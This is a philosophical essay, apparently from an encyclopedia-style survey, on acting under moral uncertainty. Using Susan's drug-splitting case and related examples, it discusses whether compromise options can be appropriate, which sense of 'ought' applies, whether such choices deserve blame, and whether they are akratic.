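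Theories with this structure can still agree that a compromise is wrong. Kaczmarek and Lloyd give an example with three options, D, E and F, and equal credence in two theories. One theory gives D a requiring reason of strength 10 and F no reason, and the other does the reverse. Both give E a justifying reason of strength 6 and no requiring reason. E is wrong on both theories because 6 is less than 10. But averaged across the two theories, D and F each have a requiring strength of only 5, so all three options are appropriate.

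E falls 4 short of being permissible on each theory, which may be too much for it to count as only slightly wrong. If its justifying strength were 9 instead of 6, it would fall only 1 short and be a unanimously rejected compromise in the full sense. Leniency about one's duties makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out.

### Cases with little middle ground

Some disagreements have no intermediate position that favours the compromise. Moderate views between an absolute ban on killing and a requirement simply to minimize deaths permit killing when enough lives are at stake. In the case of George and the trolley, a moderate view would support either pushing him or leaving him alone, but not dangling his legs over the track. But dangling him isn't the kind of compromise at issue, because it is gravely wrong on the theory that forbids pushing him.

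If one of the theories absolutely forbids an act, a compromise can be slightly wrong on that theory only by avoiding the act and falling short in some lesser way. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether she must never kill a patient or ought to end a dying patient's life when he asks her to. She could sedate him deeply until he dies of his illness. This might be slightly worse than ordinary pain relief if killing is forbidden, because it takes away his last days of awareness, and slightly worse than a quick death if she ought to do as he asks. A moderate view about killing wouldn't favour sedation, but someone who accepted the ban and saw no value in those last days might.

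It also matters whether the options come in degrees. If Susan could divide the drug in any proportion, and each further drop did a patient a little less good than the last, different weights for chimpanzee welfare would generally favour slightly different divisions. If she spread her credence over many weights, she could be almost certain that any division she chose was not exactly the best. Nobody would find this disturbing, because the right division would differ only slightly from hers. The conflict is sharper when there are only a few, very different options, as in Mining Safari.

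A compromise is most likely to lack a defender when two theories agree that something matters a great deal but disagree about whether it is good or bad. In Procreation, Jane is torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes it. Let n be the value of creating a happy person, from 1 on the first theory to −1 on the second. With the illustrative scores used earlier, the fertility programme is worth 10n, the contraception programme −10n and bed nets b. Bed nets are best if n is between −b/10 and b/10. If b is 1, they are best only on views that are close to neutral about creating people, but if b is 9, they are best on every view with n between −0.9 and 0.9.

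The same pattern appears in the other cases. Susan's split falls very slightly short on the extreme views and is best on almost every view between them, while blocking neither shaft falls further short and is best over a narrower range. So the closer a compromise comes to being right on the extreme views, the more intermediate views it is exactly right on, and the more an agent has to rule out.

Jane's compromise is unanimously rejected only if she is convinced that creating happy people matters greatly and is unsure only whether it is good or bad. Someone could believe this, but probably few people do. Jane would have to rule out neutrality, the view that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself, which many people find natural. Kaczmarek and Lloyd mention a related theory from Teruji Thomas, on which we have requiring reasons to prevent miserable lives but only justifying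 reasons to create happy ones. If the lives in Procreation would all be happy, that theory doesn't require Jane to fund births or to prevent them, and she may buy bed nets.

### Balancing values or hedging between theories

A pluralist moral theory has more than one basic value and weighs them against each other. Someone who is certain of such a theory may choose the same compromise as someone torn between two simpler theories, but for different reasons. Suppose one doctor is sure that chimpanzee welfare counts half as much as human welfare, while Susan thinks it is equally likely to count fully or not at all. They give the three options identical scores. The first doctor believes that splitting is right, so she has nothing to learn from a letter about the moral status of chimpanzees and no reason to think she is missing a better option. Susan knows that splitting is wrong. She would give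 up a little to read the letter, and would give the whole vial to one patient if she became confident enough of either view.

So people may find the compromise attractive because they have noticed that a pluralist theory is true, rather than because they are in doubt. MacAskill and colleagues think that concluding she should split gives Susan no reason to change her credences in her moral views. They are right if her doubt fully explains that conclusion. One way to check is to remove the doubt and see whether the compromise still seems attractive.

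In Susan's case, the appeal of splitting the drug may well remain even if she learns that chimpanzee welfare counts fully. Splitting would then save both patients, at a welfare of 49 each, while the supposedly right option would let Anne die so that Charlotte could reach 100. Many people would still want to split it. Splitting lowers the total by only 2 points, so a theory that gave even modest priority to the worse off would favor it. If welfare counted by its square root, for instance, splitting would score 7 + 7 = 14 and giving Charlotte everything would score 10. Susan is certain that welfare should just be added up, but readers who don't share her certainty may be judging the case by their own values.

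Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, found evidence that people do judge compromises this way. They asked participants which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three groups of people. In one scenario with equal groups, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and another would cut it by $51 for all three. Adding the benefits favours the unequal proposal, by 203 to 153. Multiplying them, a method from bargaining theory that penalizes inequality, favours the equal one, by 132,651 to 10,201. When the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal favoured by multiplying. They were dividing benefits between people, who can have a claim to a fair share, and it isn't obvious that moral theories have such a claim. But someone with the same preference would split Susan's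 drug even with no doubt about chimpanzees.

The largest experiment on compromises in moral dilemmas, reported in Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues' *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), gave 1,745 adults in the United States a story about a war. In the introductory version, the winning country can spare the enemy's civilians and let 6 million soldiers die, or end the war at once by bombing 4 million civilians to death. It can also choose something in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Subjects chose the outcome they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers, 15 of which offered intermediate options. They then did so again with a change in whether the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

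Seventy-one percent of subjects chose a compromise in at least one of the two rounds, and they chose one 58% of the time when it was available. Their answers were also fairly consistent. Guzmán and colleagues counted the contradictions in each subject's choices, meaning choices that no single ranking of outcomes could explain together. Depending on the version of the story, 58% to 64% of the subjects who compromised had no contradictions, while random answers produced a median of 61 contradictions.

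These results suggest that few people treat the ban on killing civilians as absolute, since every compromise in the experiment kills some. Only 367 subjects (21%) gave the same extreme answer throughout, and some of those always minimized deaths. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that the thought of killing innocent people sets off an emotional alarm that can't be weighed against other values. He later replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can make compromise judgements. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argue that even a version of his theory that allows compromises can't explain why those judgements are so consistent.

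Guzmán and colleagues interpret the compromises as the result of weighing two values, and they didn't measure whether subjects were unsure which moral theory was true. Consistency alone can't settle the matter, because someone who followed MEC would also be maximizing a single quantity. The fact that subjects chose intermediate options is more informative. Suppose someone is equally torn between a theory on which only civilian lives count and one on which all lives count equally. In the introductory scenario, using millions of lives spared or saved:

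| | Only civilians count (50%) | All lives count equally (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill no civilians | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Kill 2 million civilians | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Kill 4 million civilians | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The intermediate option is exactly halfway between the others on both theories, so it can never beat both. Apart from rounding, the same is true of every scenario in the experiment. Someone who used MEC to hedge between theories that simply count lives would therefore choose one of the extremes. To prefer a compromise, a person has to value further lives of one kind less as more of them are saved, as did the formula that fitted the subjects' average answers. Pluralism explains this more easily than doubt does, though doubt could still explain it if each theory already valued further lives less, or if people hedged by some rule other than MEC. The wording of the question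 also favours pluralism, since a person who hedged as Susan does wouldn't describe the compromise as morally right.

People choose compromises in a wider range of dilemmas. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 two-option dilemmas, based on film plots or on situations that AI systems might face, and added to each a compromise that preserved something important from both sides and a fourth option that changed the terms of the conflict. Five people judged each dilemma. They chose the compromise 35% of the time when a person had written the new options and 38% when GPT-5 had, often preferring it to either of the original options. They rarely chose compromises in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security. These results don't show whether participants chose a compromise out of pluralism, out of doubt, or because it was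 a better plan than the other options.

Choices like these may also depend partly on the other options available. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked people to choose among three rescue plans after a natural disaster. Two of the plans had different strengths, and people were more likely to choose one of them when the third was a worse version of it, even though the plan itself had not changed. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports experiments in which some moral judgements reversed completely when the task changed. If people partly construct their moral judgements on the spot, a preference for a compromise is weak evidence that they hold a settled pluralist theory, and equally weak evidence that they are dividing their credence between two other theories.

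## The sense in which the compromise ought to be chosen

Both of Susan's views about chimpanzees imply that she ought not to split the drug, yet under MEC she ought to split it. If "ought" has the same meaning throughout, these claims contradict each other.

MacAskill and colleagues conclude that it has two meanings. If it had only one, Susan's conclusion that she ought to split the drug would be incompatible with both of her moral views, and she would have to give them up. But the conclusion gives her no reason to doubt either. MacAskill and colleagues call an option "appropriate" if she ought to choose it in this second sense, which leaves open whether the "ought" belongs to morality or to rationality. (Philosophers who think moral doubt is irrelevant to action avoid the contradiction by denying that she ought to split the drug in any sense.)

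### Levels of moral ought

One possibility is that morality has more than one level. Theories such as utilitarianism and Kantianism belong to the first level. A person unsure what she ought to do at that level can ask what she ought to do at the second, which takes her doubt into account. Susan would then have a first-level obligation to give one patient the whole vial and a second-level obligation to split it.

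The best evidence for a second level is that we criticize people morally for taking needless moral risks. Suppose Jane thinks it very likely that eating foie gras is wrong and still orders it instead of the risotto. Even if animal welfare turns out not to matter, she seems to have done something morally objectionable, and no first-level theory that permits eating foie gras can explain why.

In *Moral Decision Guides*, Smith (2022) gives another argument. People are often too unsure of the facts to tell which act their moral theory requires, so they need rules they can use instead, such as "maximize expected value". Smith argues that these rules must themselves be moral, because advice has to be of the same kind as the question. If a painter called Raul wants to know whether orange or blue would look better in his painting, it doesn't help to tell him which colour would be financially best.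 Similarly, someone who asks what she morally ought to do needs advice about what is morally choiceworthy. Smith accepts that prudence, law and morality can share a template for making decisions, but holds that the template must use the kind of "ought" that belongs to each.

This argument is harder to apply to Susan. Smith attaches each decision rule to a particular moral theory, so a utilitarian might use one rule and an egoist another. Susan doesn't know which theory to start from, and a rule for weighing both of her theories can't belong to either. Smith's argument therefore supports a moral reading of Susan's "ought" only if some part of morality stands above the theories she is unsure about.

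The main difficulty with levels is that they may never end. If Susan can doubt her first-level views, she can also doubt whether MEC is the right rule at the second level, and then she seems to need a third. MacAskill and colleagues reply that although someone could be uncertain at any given level, it doesn't follow that anyone could be uncertain at every level at once. Human minds are limited, and it is hard to understand what doubt at the fourth level would be. They suggest that people should go up until they reach a level where they have no doubts, and follow the theory they find there. But a person can have no doubts about a theory because she has never considered it.

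They admit that this procedure is flawed, because no one who follows it can ever act on a theory she has considered but isn't certain of. This is a serious limitation, since most philosophers who have thought about MEC are uncertain of it. Treating Susan's "ought" as rational rather than moral wouldn't solve the problem, because someone can also doubt which theory of rational choice is correct.

### What a conscientious person would prefer

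Krister Bykvist, one of MacAskill's co-authors, had defended the rational reading in an earlier paper, from 2014. He argued that one of the extreme options is morally right in such cases, but that it is rational for a morally conscientious agent to choose the compromise. Rationality here means how well a person's choices fit her beliefs and preferences. A morally conscientious agent tries to find out what is right, prefers right to wrong, and cares more about avoiding grave wrongs than slight ones. If Susan has these preferences, she can use ordinary decision theory to decide what to do.

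This account has the advantage of needing no special moral "ought" for people in doubt. It uses only conscientiousness and rational choice, both familiar from outside the debate. It also removes the contradiction, since an act can be rational for Susan without being right.

The definition of a conscientious agent doesn't specify how much more she cares about grave wrongs than minor ones, or whether she also minds doing wrong as such. Suppose Susan gives each wrong act a penalty equal to the amount by which it falls short of the best option, plus a fixed amount f. Splitting the drug is certain to be wrong, so its expected penalty is 1.5 + f. Giving everything to either patient has an even chance of being wrong, so its expected penalty is 25 + f/2. Splitting is still better if f is less than 47. Susan would refuse the compromise only if she minded doing wrong as such almost as much as the 50-point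 loss from letting the wrong patient die.

An argument in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) implies that f should be zero. If avoiding wrongdoing were a worthy goal in itself, people could pursue it by making themselves incompetent, because morality requires less of people who can do less. Suppose you will soon be able to help someone a lot, a little or not at all, and you know yourself well enough to predict that you will wrongly help only a little. If you became unable to help at all, through no fault of your own, you would avoid acting wrongly, but a conscientious person wouldn't welcome this. The essay concludes that such a person ultimately cares about how choiceworthy her acts are. On that view, it matters that splitting the drug is only slightly wrong, but not that it is certain to be wrong.

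The rational reading is hard to apply to people who aren't conscientious. If Susan cared nothing about morality, splitting the drug wouldn't serve her preferences, yet it still seems that she ought to do it. MacAskill and colleagues answer that an act can be virtuous in one respect if a person with the relevant virtue would do it. Kant's shopkeeper gives correct change only because cheating would be bad for business, but he does what an honest person would do. In the same way, an indifferent Susan should do what a conscientious and rational person with her credences would do. As they recognize, this is a kind of moral "ought", so the rational reading must rely partly on morality to apply to everyone.

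Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, takes the opposite approach and makes the answer depend on what the agent actually wants. People weigh morality against their own interests and other concerns, and Makins thinks this isn't irrational. Read as a theory of how to achieve one's ends, MEC is too demanding if it requires people to care only about morality, and unrealistic if it assumes they already do. He proposes replacing an option's choiceworthiness on a theory with how much the agent would desire the option if she supposed the theory was true. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

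To see how this could work for Susan, suppose that even if chimpanzee welfare counted fully, she would give Charlotte's welfare only a fraction m of the weight she gives Anne's. With equal credence in the two views, the options would score:

- All to Anne: 50
- Split: 49 + 24.5m
- All to Charlotte: 50m

If m is 1/2, splitting scores 61.25, compared with 50 for giving everything to Anne and 25 for giving everything to Charlotte. Splitting is best whenever m is greater than about 0.04, so Susan doesn't have to be especially conscientious to choose the compromise.

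Makins's proposal also doesn't need a common unit for different theories, because every number measures the strength of one person's desires. It can even handle the Ten Commandments, which forbid things without assigning them values. He rejects the objection that desires formed under different suppositions can't be meaningfully compared. We have no trouble comparing how likely two things are under different suppositions, and he thinks the same is true of desires.

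The drawback is that the theory requires no particular commitment to morality. If m were 0.02, Susan would give Anne everything and let Charlotte die, and Makins would have to call this rational. He can still say that her preferences are morally bad. But someone who wants to know what she ought to do about her moral doubts may be asking how much to care about them, and she can't learn that from an account that starts from her existing desires.

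### If one of the extremes is right

Peter Graham is a leading defender of objectivism, the view that whether an act is wrong depends on the facts of the situation and not on the agent's beliefs or evidence about them. In an example from his *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. Chen has every reason to think this is harmless, but the switch is connected to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Objectivists think it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, though she wouldn't be to blame. Graham rejects the idea that "wrong" has both an objective and a subjective sense. He thinks that when a conscientious person asks what it would be wrong to do, she is asking a single question.

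In a 2010 article, Graham holds that it would be wrong for Jackson's doctor, Jill, to prescribe the drug that only partly cures John, but a much graver wrong to kill him. A conscientious doctor would therefore accept the slight wrong to avoid risking the grave one. The same reasoning applies to Susan if she can compare how grave the wrongs are on her two views. In her case, the right act is to give Charlotte everything. According to Field, Graham thinks an agent in this kind of case would deserve blame for choosing the right option, because she would be taking such a great risk.

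Graham and Bykvist therefore agree that one of the extremes is right and that a conscientious person would choose the compromise. Graham's main claim is about wrongness and Bykvist's is about rationality, and someone could accept both.

Graham supports his view with an analogy. Suppose a selfish man becomes convinced that only pleasure and pain affect how well off he is. If he is unsure how his options will turn out, he can estimate how much pleasure and pain each might bring and use a decision theory to choose between them. He doesn't need a second theory of well-being for cases of uncertainty. Graham thinks a conscientious person can combine an objective moral theory with a decision theory in the same way.

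It is less clear what kind of "ought" the decision theory provides. Graham first described it as a pragmatic "ought", which depends on the agent's goals. In this sense, a devil who wants to cause suffering ought to cause a plague instead of an earthquake if the plague would cause more. Smith objects that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug whether or not she cares about acting morally. Graham later changed his account to refer to the goals we think Jill should ideally have. But Smith points out that there are many ideals, including financial and athletic ones. If we have a moral ideal in mind when we say that Jill ought to prescribe the drug, the "ought" is moral after all.

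Smith also argues that Graham hasn't avoided the conflict he complains about. Graham rejects two moral "oughts" because they wouldn't give agents a single answer about what to do. But on his own view, Jill morally ought not to prescribe the safe drug and pragmatically ought to prescribe it. This is a good reply to Graham's complaint, but it doesn't refute objectivism, because an objectivist could say that Jill should act on the pragmatic "ought" and use her moral theory only to judge how bad each outcome would be.

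Graham also bases an argument on advice. Someone who knew that chimpanzee welfare counted fully would tell Susan that she ought to give Charlotte the whole vial, which suggests that what she ought to do depends on the facts. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* responds that advisers with incomplete information use "ought" in the same way. An adviser who was 97% sure that chimpanzee welfare counted fully should also tell Susan that she ought to give Charlotte the whole vial, because that would have the highest expected choiceworthiness, even with a 3% chance that it was the worst thing she could do. So the way people give advice doesn't show that "ought" always refers to what is in fact best.

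### If the compromise is right after all

Michael Zimmerman thinks that obligations depend on evidence. In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (2007), he considers someone who has promised to return a book by Friday. He thinks this person's duty is to do whatever gives the best prospect of keeping the promise, and he calls this the Prospective View. He rejects two other answers, both from the philosopher W. D. Ross. In 1930, Ross held that the duty is to get the book back in time, so the person has done his duty if the book arrives and failed if it gets lost in the post, regardless of how carefully he packed it. By 1939, Ross had come to think that the duty is only to try.

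Zimmerman developed the view in books published in 2008 and 2014. It implies that Jill, the doctor in Jackson's example, is morally obliged to prescribe the safe drug. His argument relies on the rule that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious doctor would prescribe the safe drug even though she knew it wasn't the best, so prescribing it can't be wrong.

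If Zimmerman is right, Susan's two views are hypotheses about how much Charlotte's welfare is worth. Each implies that splitting the drug is slightly worse than another option, but neither settles whether splitting is wrong, because that depends on how well her evidence supports each hypothesis. If it supports them equally, she ought to split the drug, and this contradicts neither hypothesis. Field notes that a person can be unsure how good an outcome would be and still be sure that an act is impermissible because it is too risky. On the Prospective View, Susan is in this position about giving either patient the whole vial.

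This solution is limited because Susan might believe that obligations depend on the facts and be unsure only which facts matter. All the theories she takes seriously would then imply that the compromise is wrong, even if Zimmerman were right and those theories were mistaken. If she gave some credence to the Prospective View, not all of them would imply this, but she would also be unsure whether obligations depend on the facts.

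Many moral doubts also seem to be directly about obligation. A doctor who wonders whether she must never kill a patient isn't obviously asking how valuable something is. Zimmerman would say that any moral theory can be expressed in terms of how well an act suits the agent's situation, which is a matter of degree. The doctor's doubt would then be about how badly killing suits her situation, and her actual duty would depend on her evidence about this. Someone who believes in an absolute ban on killing might feel that this replaces the doctor's question with a different one.

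Another difficulty is that Susan's credences may not match her evidence. Suppose the arguments she has read make it 99% likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully, but she remains undecided. MEC applied to her own credences implies that she ought to split the drug, whereas the Prospective View implies that she ought to give Charlotte all of it. If careful reflection always favours the true moral theory, the Prospective View may even have the same implications as objectivism whenever the only uncertainty is moral. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, argues that the reasons for rejecting objectivism also count against the Prospective View, because people can be just as ignorant of what their evidence supports as they are of the facts.

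In his 2014 book, Zimmerman argued that his disagreement with Graham is only about terminology. They do give a conscientious person the same advice, but two of Smith's characters show what is left to disagree about. Liz thinks morality requires producing the most utility, and she maximizes expected utility because it is the best rule she can use. Ned thinks morality requires maximizing expected utility. They would always make the same choices, but if a choice turned out badly, Liz would think she had done wrong without being to blame, while Ned would think he had done nothing wrong.

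### Objective, subjective and super-subjective

Brian Hedden and Sung instead distinguish three kinds of "should". What a person objectively should do depends on the facts and the true moral theory. What she subjectively should do depends on her beliefs about the facts and on the true moral theory. What she super-subjectively should do depends on her beliefs about both the facts and morality. The table applies these distinctions to Jill, who has no doubts about morality, and to Susan, who has no doubts about the facts.

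| | Jill | Susan |
|---|---|---|
| Objectively should | Prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure | Give Charlotte everything |
| Subjectively should | Prescribe drug A | Give Charlotte everything |
| Super-subjectively should | Prescribe drug A | Split the drug |

As the table shows, Jill needs only a subjective "should" to justify choosing the safe drug, and most philosophers accept that there is one. Susan's compromise requires a super-subjective "should", whose existence a person can deny while accepting everything about Jill. Anyone who defends the compromise by analogy with Jill therefore has to show that this further "should" exists.

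This division differs from the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which distinguishes facts, beliefs and evidence but does not separate doubt about morality from doubt about facts. The encyclopedia also uses Andrew Sepielli's names for two sides in the dispute. "Debaters" think "ought" has one meaning and argue about what it depends on, as Graham and Zimmerman do about moral wrongness. "Dividers", such as Smith, think it has several legitimate meanings.

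Dividers have to explain which "ought" Susan should follow when they conflict. If the objective "ought" had more authority whenever we know what it requires, that would rule out the compromise, because Susan knows that she objectively ought not to split the drug. Muñoz and Spencer argue that cases like the miners give us reason to abandon this view. Susan's knowledge also gives her little guidance. She knows that the objective "ought" rules out splitting the drug, but not which of the other two options it requires, and one of those is far worse than splitting it.

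Jay Geyer argues that a rule for acting under moral uncertainty should be a rule of rationality, because a moral rule would create conflicting duties. If chimpanzee welfare counts fully, Susan has a moral duty to give Charlotte all of the drug. If MEC is also a moral rule, she has a moral duty to split the drug, so she will violate a moral duty whatever she does. If MEC is a rule of rationality, her only moral duty is to give Charlotte all of the drug, and she can fulfil it.

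Someone who believes in levels of moral "ought" could reply that these duties don't compete, because one depends on what is true and the other on what Susan believes. Jill's case has the same structure, so anyone who thinks she has a moral duty to prescribe the safe drug, although another drug is objectively right, already accepts this kind of conflict. On the rational reading, at least one of Susan's options violates no moral duty, but she can't tell which, and she would have to act irrationally to choose it. Geyer's argument therefore replaces a conflict within morality with one between morality and rationality, which is the kind of conflict Smith found in Graham's account.

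### Blame for a slight wrong

If splitting the drug is wrong and Susan knows it, she might seem to deserve blame. Zimmerman can deny that she does anything wrong. People who think she does wrong have to explain why she isn't to blame for doing it knowingly.

Objectivists think blameless wrongdoing is common. In Graham's example, a man takes someone else's jacket from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like his own. He violates the owner's rights, but nobody should resent him for an innocent mistake. Chen would even deserve blame for not flipping the switch, since as far as she knows she would be refusing to help Gomez for no reason. But Susan knows that her act is wrong, while the man and Chen don't. The closest precedent is Jill. On the objectivist view, she knows that prescribing the safe drug is wrong, but it would be absurd to blame her.

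MacAskill and colleagues argue that Susan has a valid excuse. She has tried hard to find out which option is right and failed, and she does something slightly wrong to avoid the risk of doing something terrible. They think she would deserve blame if she cared only about whether her acts were wrong and ignored how wrong they were.

They also think that Susan's choice is commendable, which an excuse alone can't explain. The man with the wrong jacket has an excuse, but nobody praises him for taking it. If Susan deserves moral praise, she must have done something morally good by splitting the drug. This fits a second-level moral "ought", or the virtue of conscientiousness, better than a bare requirement of rationality.

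The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objects to excuses based on moral ignorance. If such ignorance were an excuse, Hitler would seem not to be to blame for the Holocaust as long as he was certain it was right. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty is no excuse. They say Susan's case differs because she considered all the moral arguments and facts available to her and did her best to reach the truth. If she had formed her credences carelessly, they would no longer think she deserved praise.

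Harman's deeper argument is that people who believe a wrong act is morally required don't care enough about what makes it wrong. Seeing that an act is wrong because it hurts someone, for example, is a way of caring about that person. MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who has done her best to identify what makes acts wrong has done all we can expect of her. It would be better if she had found the truth, but failing to find it doesn't make her less praiseworthy.

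Harman's argument has little force against Susan's compromise. Susan doesn't falsely believe that splitting the drug is right. At worst, she has too little confidence that Charlotte's welfare matters. If this means that she cares too little about Charlotte, she still cares enough to save her life. If Susan were instead 99% sure that chimpanzee welfare counted for nothing, then under MEC she would give Anne the whole vial and let Charlotte die. If she had reached this credence through honest inquiry and misleading arguments, MacAskill and colleagues would excuse her, but Harman would still blame her for not caring enough about Charlotte.

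## Whether choosing the compromise is akrasia

Even if Susan deserves no blame for splitting the drug, her choice might be irrational. She is certain that splitting it is wrong, yet she does it freely and deliberately. That seems like akrasia, acting intentionally against one's judgement of what one ought to do. A typical example is a smoker who lights a cigarette while believing he ought not to.

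The accusation goes as follows:

1. Susan is certain that splitting the drug is morally wrong.
2. Only moral considerations bear on her choice, so she is certain that she ought not to split it.
3. A rational person doesn't do what she is certain she ought not to do.
4. Therefore, if Susan splits the drug, she is irrational.

A parallel accusation concerns her character. If a morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, then Susan isn't conscientious.

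Step 2 matters because people sometimes think they have good enough reasons to do something immoral. Someone who breaks a promise to save his business isn't akratic if he is certain that this is morally wrong but judges that he ought, all things considered, to do it. Susan has no interests of her own at stake, so she can't defend herself in this way. Someone who thinks, like Zimmerman, that obligations depend on evidence would reject step 1, but anyone who accepts that splitting is wrong and still thinks it rational has to find a fault in step 3.

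Unlike the smoker, who believes that not smoking is better, Susan may have no particular better option in mind. She knows that some other option is better than splitting the drug, but if she gives her two views equal credence, there is no particular option she believes is better.

Descriptions of akrasia don't always distinguish knowing which option is better from knowing only that some option is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, the moral philosopher R. M. Hare agreed with Socrates that nobody can do one thing while genuinely holding that he ought to do something else instead. Socrates described such a person as believing that he could be doing something better. Taken literally, that description fits Susan. But she can obviously split the drug while sincerely believing that one of the other options is better, so Hare's claim is plausible only about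 people who know which option that is.

Donald Davidson's account of why weakness of will is irrational also depends on comparing particular options. As Tenenbaum explains it, a weak-willed person judges that A is better than B, all things considered, but by choosing B she also judges unconditionally that B is better than A. The irrationality lies in the conflict between the two judgements. Because Susan has equal credence in her two views, she doesn't judge that giving Anne everything is better than splitting the drug, nor that giving Charlotte everything is, so this conflict doesn't arise.

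### The enkratic principle

The best-known version of step 3 comes from John Broome, who holds that rationality requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do. Philosophers call this the enkratic principle, after the Greek word for self-control. Broome applies it only when the person believes that she would do the act if she intended to and wouldn't do it otherwise. Without these conditions, the principle would imply that people are irrational for not intending things they expect to do anyway or couldn't bring about by intending them.

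Broome's principle is about what a person should intend, so to apply it to Susan we have to restate her belief as one about what she ought to do. If she ought not to split the drug, she ought to give the whole vial to one patient or the other. She would do this if she intended to and wouldn't otherwise, so she meets both of Broome's conditions, and the principle requires her to intend it. To carry out this intention she has to pick a patient, which raises her expected shortfall from 1.5 to 25.

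Strangely, the principle doesn't require Susan to intend to give the vial to whichever patient ought to have it. That would be a better intention, but she fails one of Broome's conditions because she doesn't believe that forming it would lead her to choose the right patient. The principle requires her to stop splitting the drug but doesn't help her avoid the worst outcome.

### Wedgwood's counterexamples

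Wedgwood (2013), in *Akrasia and Uncertainty*, argues that the enkratic principle is false unless it is severely restricted. He notes that people hold some beliefs more confidently than others, and that they can describe what they do more or less specifically. "Moving one's hands", for example, is less specific than "signing a cheque to pay November's phone bill". Broome's principle is most convincing when someone is completely certain that she ought to do a particular act, described in enough detail to include everything important about it. Wedgwood then considers cases where she is less than certain, and cases where the description leaves out something important.

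Suppose you must choose between A and B and are very confident, but not certain, that you ought to do A. A is only slightly better than B if you are right, but if you are wrong it is astronomically worse and might destroy the world. Wedgwood thinks you could rationally intend to do B. If being very confident of something is enough for believing it, you could then rationally fail to intend what you believe you ought to do.

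This might suggest that the principle should apply only to beliefs people are certain of. Wedgwood's other counterexample, modeled on Jackson's case of the three drugs, is meant to rule out this restriction. You are certain that you ought to do either A or B, but you have no idea which, and the wrong one would be disastrous. You are also certain that you ought not to do C, which is worse than the right option but far less bad than the wrong one. Wedgwood thinks you might be rational without intending to avoid C.

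In this case you are certain that you ought to do A or B, but that isn't specific enough. "Do A or B" describes two very different acts, and you ought to do it only in the sense that one of them is the act you ought to do. Similarly, Susan is certain that she ought to give the whole vial to one patient, but giving it to one of them is best, and giving it to the other would let a patient die whose welfare matters.

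Wedgwood concludes that the enkratic principle holds only for someone who is certain which fully specified option she ought to take. If Susan were certain that she ought to give Charlotte the whole vial, she would be irrational not to intend to. But she isn't certain that she ought to give it all to Charlotte, or that she ought to give it all to Anne, so the restricted principle doesn't apply to her.

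### Choosing the right "ought"

Wedgwood supports his counterexamples mainly by appealing to the judgement that the agent could be rational. Someone who firmly believes the original principle could instead say that the agent in the three-option case is irrational to do C. But they would then have to say the same of Jill, who is certain that the drug she prescribes isn't the best one for John.

They could avoid criticizing Jill by using a sense of "ought" that depends on her information, because she ought to prescribe the safe drug in that sense. Similarly, Susan ought to split the drug in the sense that depends on her moral doubt. If the enkratic principle is about this "ought", Susan obeys it by splitting the drug.

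The principle can't hold for every sense of "ought", so Wedgwood assumes that it holds for only one. Wedgwood imagines an extremely reliable oracle who announces that you ought to do something in one sense and ought not to do it in another. You would have to believe the oracle, and if the principle held for both senses, rationality would require you to intend to do the act and also to intend not to do it. Susan would face the same conflicting requirements without an oracle.

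An accuser could still try to condemn Susan but not Jill by saying that the relevant "ought" depends on a person's doubts about the facts but not on her doubts about morality. Jill then ought to prescribe the safe drug, while Susan is certain that she ought not to split her drug. This view is consistent but odd for someone who relies on the enkratic principle. Under that principle, a person who is certain of a false moral theory would be irrational not to intend what she believes it requires. It is hard to see why what is rational for her should depend on her moral beliefs when she is certain but not when she is unsure.

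Choosing a different "ought" also wouldn't make the restricted principle apply more widely. Wedgwood adapts Timothy Williamson's argument about the limits of knowledge to a series of cases, each slightly different from the one before. In the first, it is rational to be highly confident that you ought to do something, and in the last, it is rational to be highly confident that it isn't the case that you ought to. Somewhere in the middle, only an intermediate level of confidence is rational. Even there, either you ought to do it or it isn't the case that you ought to, so there is a truth about what you ought to do that you can't rationally be confident of. Wedgwood thinks this applies to every non-trivial sense of "ought". A principle that covers only people who are certain will therefore always leave out some cases in which people have to act.

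### A principle for people who are unsure

Wedgwood wants a more general principle that explains why the restricted one is true. He starts from the fact that options can fall slightly or atrociously short of what a person ought to do. This gives each option a degree of choiceworthiness. A rational person, he proposes, has the intention with the greatest expected choiceworthiness. For an intention to do A, this is

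the sum, over all possibilities W, of P(W, given that one intends A) × V(W)

where P is the probability it is rational to assign to W, and V(W) is the choiceworthiness of what one does if W is true. The possibilities cover moral questions as well as factual ones. If Susan is sure to carry out whatever she intends, the intention to give either patient everything scores 50 and the intention to split the drug scores 73.5, as under MEC. If she might spill some of the drug while dividing it, that risk would lower the score for intending to split it.

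The restricted enkratic principle follows as a special case. If it is rational for you to be certain that you ought to do A, then A is more choiceworthy than the alternatives in every possibility you should take seriously, so intending A has the highest expected choiceworthiness. If you are certain that you ought to do A but shouldn't be, you are already irrational in another way.

On Wedgwood's view, Susan must therefore split the drug to avoid akrasia. If she accepted his principle and gave Anne all of the drug, her intentions would conflict with her expectations about how choiceworthy her options are.

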